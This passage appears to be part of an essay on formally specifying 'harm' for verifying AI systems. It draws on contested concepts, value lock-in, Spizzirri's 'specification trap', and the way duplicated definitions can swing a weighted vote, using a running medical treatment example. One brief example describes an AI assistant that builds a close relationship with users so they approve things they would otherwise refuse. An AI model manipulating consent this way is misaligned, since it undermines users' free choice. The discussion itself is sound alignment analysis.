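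*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not clearly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters to a modeller because better evidence could help set w if doctors don't know whether a sedated patient feels pain. But if they know everything relevant about the contented patient and still disagree, somebody has to make a choice.

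### Will people ever agree on what harm is?

People also disagree about familiar cases. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts, such as art and democracy, "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary championship in which teams bowl at something like skittles, without points or judges. The team that plays best is the champion, but one team's supporters care most about speed, another's about direction and another's about spin. No general principle can settle which of them is right.

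Gallie insists that their arguments still have a point. A brilliant performance by the fast team may convert a wavering supporter of another team and show that team's loyal supporters that their side has to improve. An argument can therefore have force even for people it doesn't convert. Similarly, objections to the temporal account of harm led Unruh to refine it, which improved the account without ending the dispute.

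However, harm doesn't meet all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Such a concept must credit someone with a valued achievement, and harm is the opposite, although avoiding harm might qualify. People who use the concept must also all accept the authority of some original example, as people with rival views of democracy accept a long tradition of revolts against inequality. People who disagree about how to define harm still agree on clear cases, such as a broken nose, but have no comparable tradition to interpret.

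Gallie also considers the objection that people who seem to contest one concept may be using one word for several. Bradley's complaint that the concept of harm is a jumble amounts to this objection. But even if people took his advice and replaced "harm" with several more precise terms, a hospital would still have to decide how much each one matters, and people could dispute that for just as long.

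### Does a longer list prevent lock-in?

If moral views keep changing, a fixed definition may outlast the views it expresses. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that any specification will leave out considerations that people later recognise as important. In its example, a system built in 2026 gives too little weight to digital minds, and by the time people see the mistake in 2050, such systems are too entrenched to modify. The argument depends largely on this entrenchment, because an incomplete specification doesn't lock anything in if people can still replace it.

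Formal definitions are harder to adapt to gradual changes in opinion. A court can read "cruel treatment" more broadly than its drafters did without changing the wording of the law. The precision that lets a program check a formula such as "w ≥ 3" leaves no room for that kind of reinterpretation, although people can change how they measure w.

Under the "any" rule, a guarantee also covers an unlisted definition if every case it counts as harm is also harm under at least one listed definition. If the hospital later adopts a minimum of 4, the old proof still applies, because anyone below 4 is also below 5. But suppose a type A patient ends at 6 after an operation he had refused. He is unharmed under all three definitions, so a proof based on them doesn't rule out treatment without consent, which some people regard as harm.

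Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the danger is "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. There are four kinds, depending on what is fixed: the model's parameters, its objective, human oversight, or the concepts through which it interprets values. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed. By this test, the treatment example is closed however many definitions it has, because nothing that happens to a patient can change the definitions or introduce the concept of consent. Spizzirri adds that multi-objective methods only postpone the choice between values.

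### What can be missing?

The easiest omission to fix is a definition that can be written using what the model already includes. For example, someone might propose to count only catastrophes as harm, meaning a well-being below 1. Waiting and the drug are certain to avoid catastrophe, and surgery avoids it with probability 0.8. The model already includes well-being, so the engineer only has to add one formula.

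Some accounts of harm don't fit the list's format. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston says that the philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts only comparisons, such as that an act leaves someone worse off than a second act would have and better off than a third. Eggleston rejects this and defends the standard view that an act can simply harm someone. A checker that labels each run as harmful or harmless assumes the standard view.

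A definition on the list can also be formalized incorrectly. Suppose a more detailed model includes the week after surgery, when w is 2 for every patient. Under G (w ≥ 5), every operation then counts as harm. People who hold the temporal account but care only about lasting losses would want F G (w ≥ 5), which means that w eventually stays at 5 or above. With this formula, surgery again avoids temporal harm with probability 0.8.

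Rewording a definition doesn't help if the model's states leave out a concept the definition needs. *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2023) quotes Ann Cudd's definition of oppression as an "institutionally structured harm". If a hospital sent mostly patients from one poor district for risky surgery, that might be such a harm even if each operation were defensible by itself. The treatment example follows one patient and doesn't record where he lives, so no formula about its runs can express the complaint.

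An engineer can test for this problem by looking for two cases that people judge differently but the model represents identically. Spizzirri describes an AI assistant that must get its users' consent, which at first means their explicit approval. The assistant later builds such a close relationship with them that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. A model that records only "approved" or "not approved" records this approval the same way as free consent. Like "mother", "consent" covered two things that nobody had needed to distinguish.

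### How duplicate definitions can decide the result

Near-copies of a definition can change the result of a weighted sum as well as a majority vote. With equal weights, the doctor's three actions tie at 0.67. Adding a second temporal definition with a level of 4.9 instead of 5 breaks the tie, even though it gives the same verdict as the original on every outcome in the model. Surgery then wins with 0.7, against 0.625 for each of the others. The table shows the results of duplicating each definition in turn, with equal weight on all four entries.

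| Definition listed twice | Wait | Drug | Surgery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.60 | Wait |
| Temporal | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.70 | Surgery |
| Non-comparative | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Drug |

The supporters of any definition can get the action they favour by listing their definition twice. Duplicates also loosen the union bound, because it adds up the probabilities for all the entries and so counts the same one twice. Exact copies don't change the result under the "any" rule or the achievable trade-offs, since a copy's probability always equals the original's.

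Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 work on "clones", which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates them with a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. If six people prefer the Indian restaurant and four prefer the Chinese one, the Indian restaurant wins 6 points to 4 under the Borda count. In this method, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. If the ballot instead lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, and everyone slightly prefers the upper floor, that floor wins with 14 points, while the Indian restaurant gets 12 and the lower floor gets 4.

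Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an answer can also distort a standard method of training language models on human preferences, one closely related to the Borda count. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. In an experiment with answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard method's results significantly more than the alternative's.

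This solution doesn't transfer directly to definitions of harm, because clones are options, whereas definitions are more like voters, and two voters who agree should count twice. Two definitions can also give similar verdicts without expressing the same view. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that extremists from opposite sides can be clones if every voter ranks them at the bottom. Likewise, a non-comparative definition with a minimum of 4.5 agrees with the temporal definition on every outcome in the treatment example, although their supporters reject each other's accounts.

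A safer method is to set each account's weight first, for instance from credences, and then divide it among the different wordings of that account. If the two temporal definitions share a weight of 1/3, the three-way tie returns. Someone still has to decide which definitions belong to the same account, and a group that wants more influence will say that its wording is a separate account.

### Who may change the list, and what does it cost?

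Under the "any" rule, adding a definition can only make a guarantee stricter. Removing one can only weaken it, so a developer whose system violates a definition has a reason to want it removed. A regulator could let outsiders propose additions and require independent approval for removals. Additions also need some control, because a definition that counts everyone below 9 as harmed would forbid all three treatments. With equal weights, adding or removing a definition can favour one side. Dropping the counterfactual definition, for example, breaks the tie in favour of surgery.

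The work needed to recheck a system depends on what has changed. Suppose that, for every policy, the probability of violating at least one of three definitions is at most 0.03. If a new check shows that the probability of violating a fourth is at most 0.01, the union bound limits the probability of violating any of the four to 0.04, without repeating the old checks. A proof that no policy can meet a certain set of requirements also still holds when more are added, because extra requirements can't make the set achievable. If the system already has a policy, the engineer can compute how often it violates the new definition, and has to search for another policy only if that rate is unacceptable.

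Changing the model's states takes more work. Recording whether a patient freely agreed to treatment can double the number of states, and somebody has to estimate the new probabilities. The old proofs are about the old model, so the engineer must redo them or show that they still hold for the new one. A hospital can apply a revised definition to past patients only if it kept the underlying measurements as well as the verdicts.

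Spizzirri wants a system's values to develop continuously through its interactions with people, and dismisses periodic updates as replacing "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". This is hard to combine with formal verification, because a proof about one specification doesn't cover its replacement. Spizzirri concedes that such values could drift or be manipulated, and that verifying them would be at least as hard as verifying fixed ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends changing the goals of AI systems as moral understanding improves, but warns that unintentional drift would be a serious mistake. Numbered versions of a list allow deliberate changes without unintentional drift, because each version stays fixed while engineers check it and people can revise it afterwards. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools under outside supervision, which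 would include a program that advises a doctor.

Supporters of explicit lists can also reply that the realistic alternative is a trained model, whose values are harder to change. Anyone can read a list, object to one line and see whether the next version corrects it. Spizzirri's own criticism of Constitutional AI supports this reply. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles, and Spizzirri objects that the balance between them ends up hidden in the network, where even its designers can't see it. In a related result, Procaccia and colleagues prove that when people's preferences differ, no algorithm can always recover the average strength of those preferences from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

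Editing the list of definitions changes only what the checker tests, not how the AI system makes decisions. If those decisions come from a neural network, engineers may have to retrain it or restrict its actions before patients notice any difference. People must also still be able to see what needs changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that AI systems learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the result, which could entrench false beliefs. A hospital that revises its list by asking patients what harms them should therefore include people who have never used its system.
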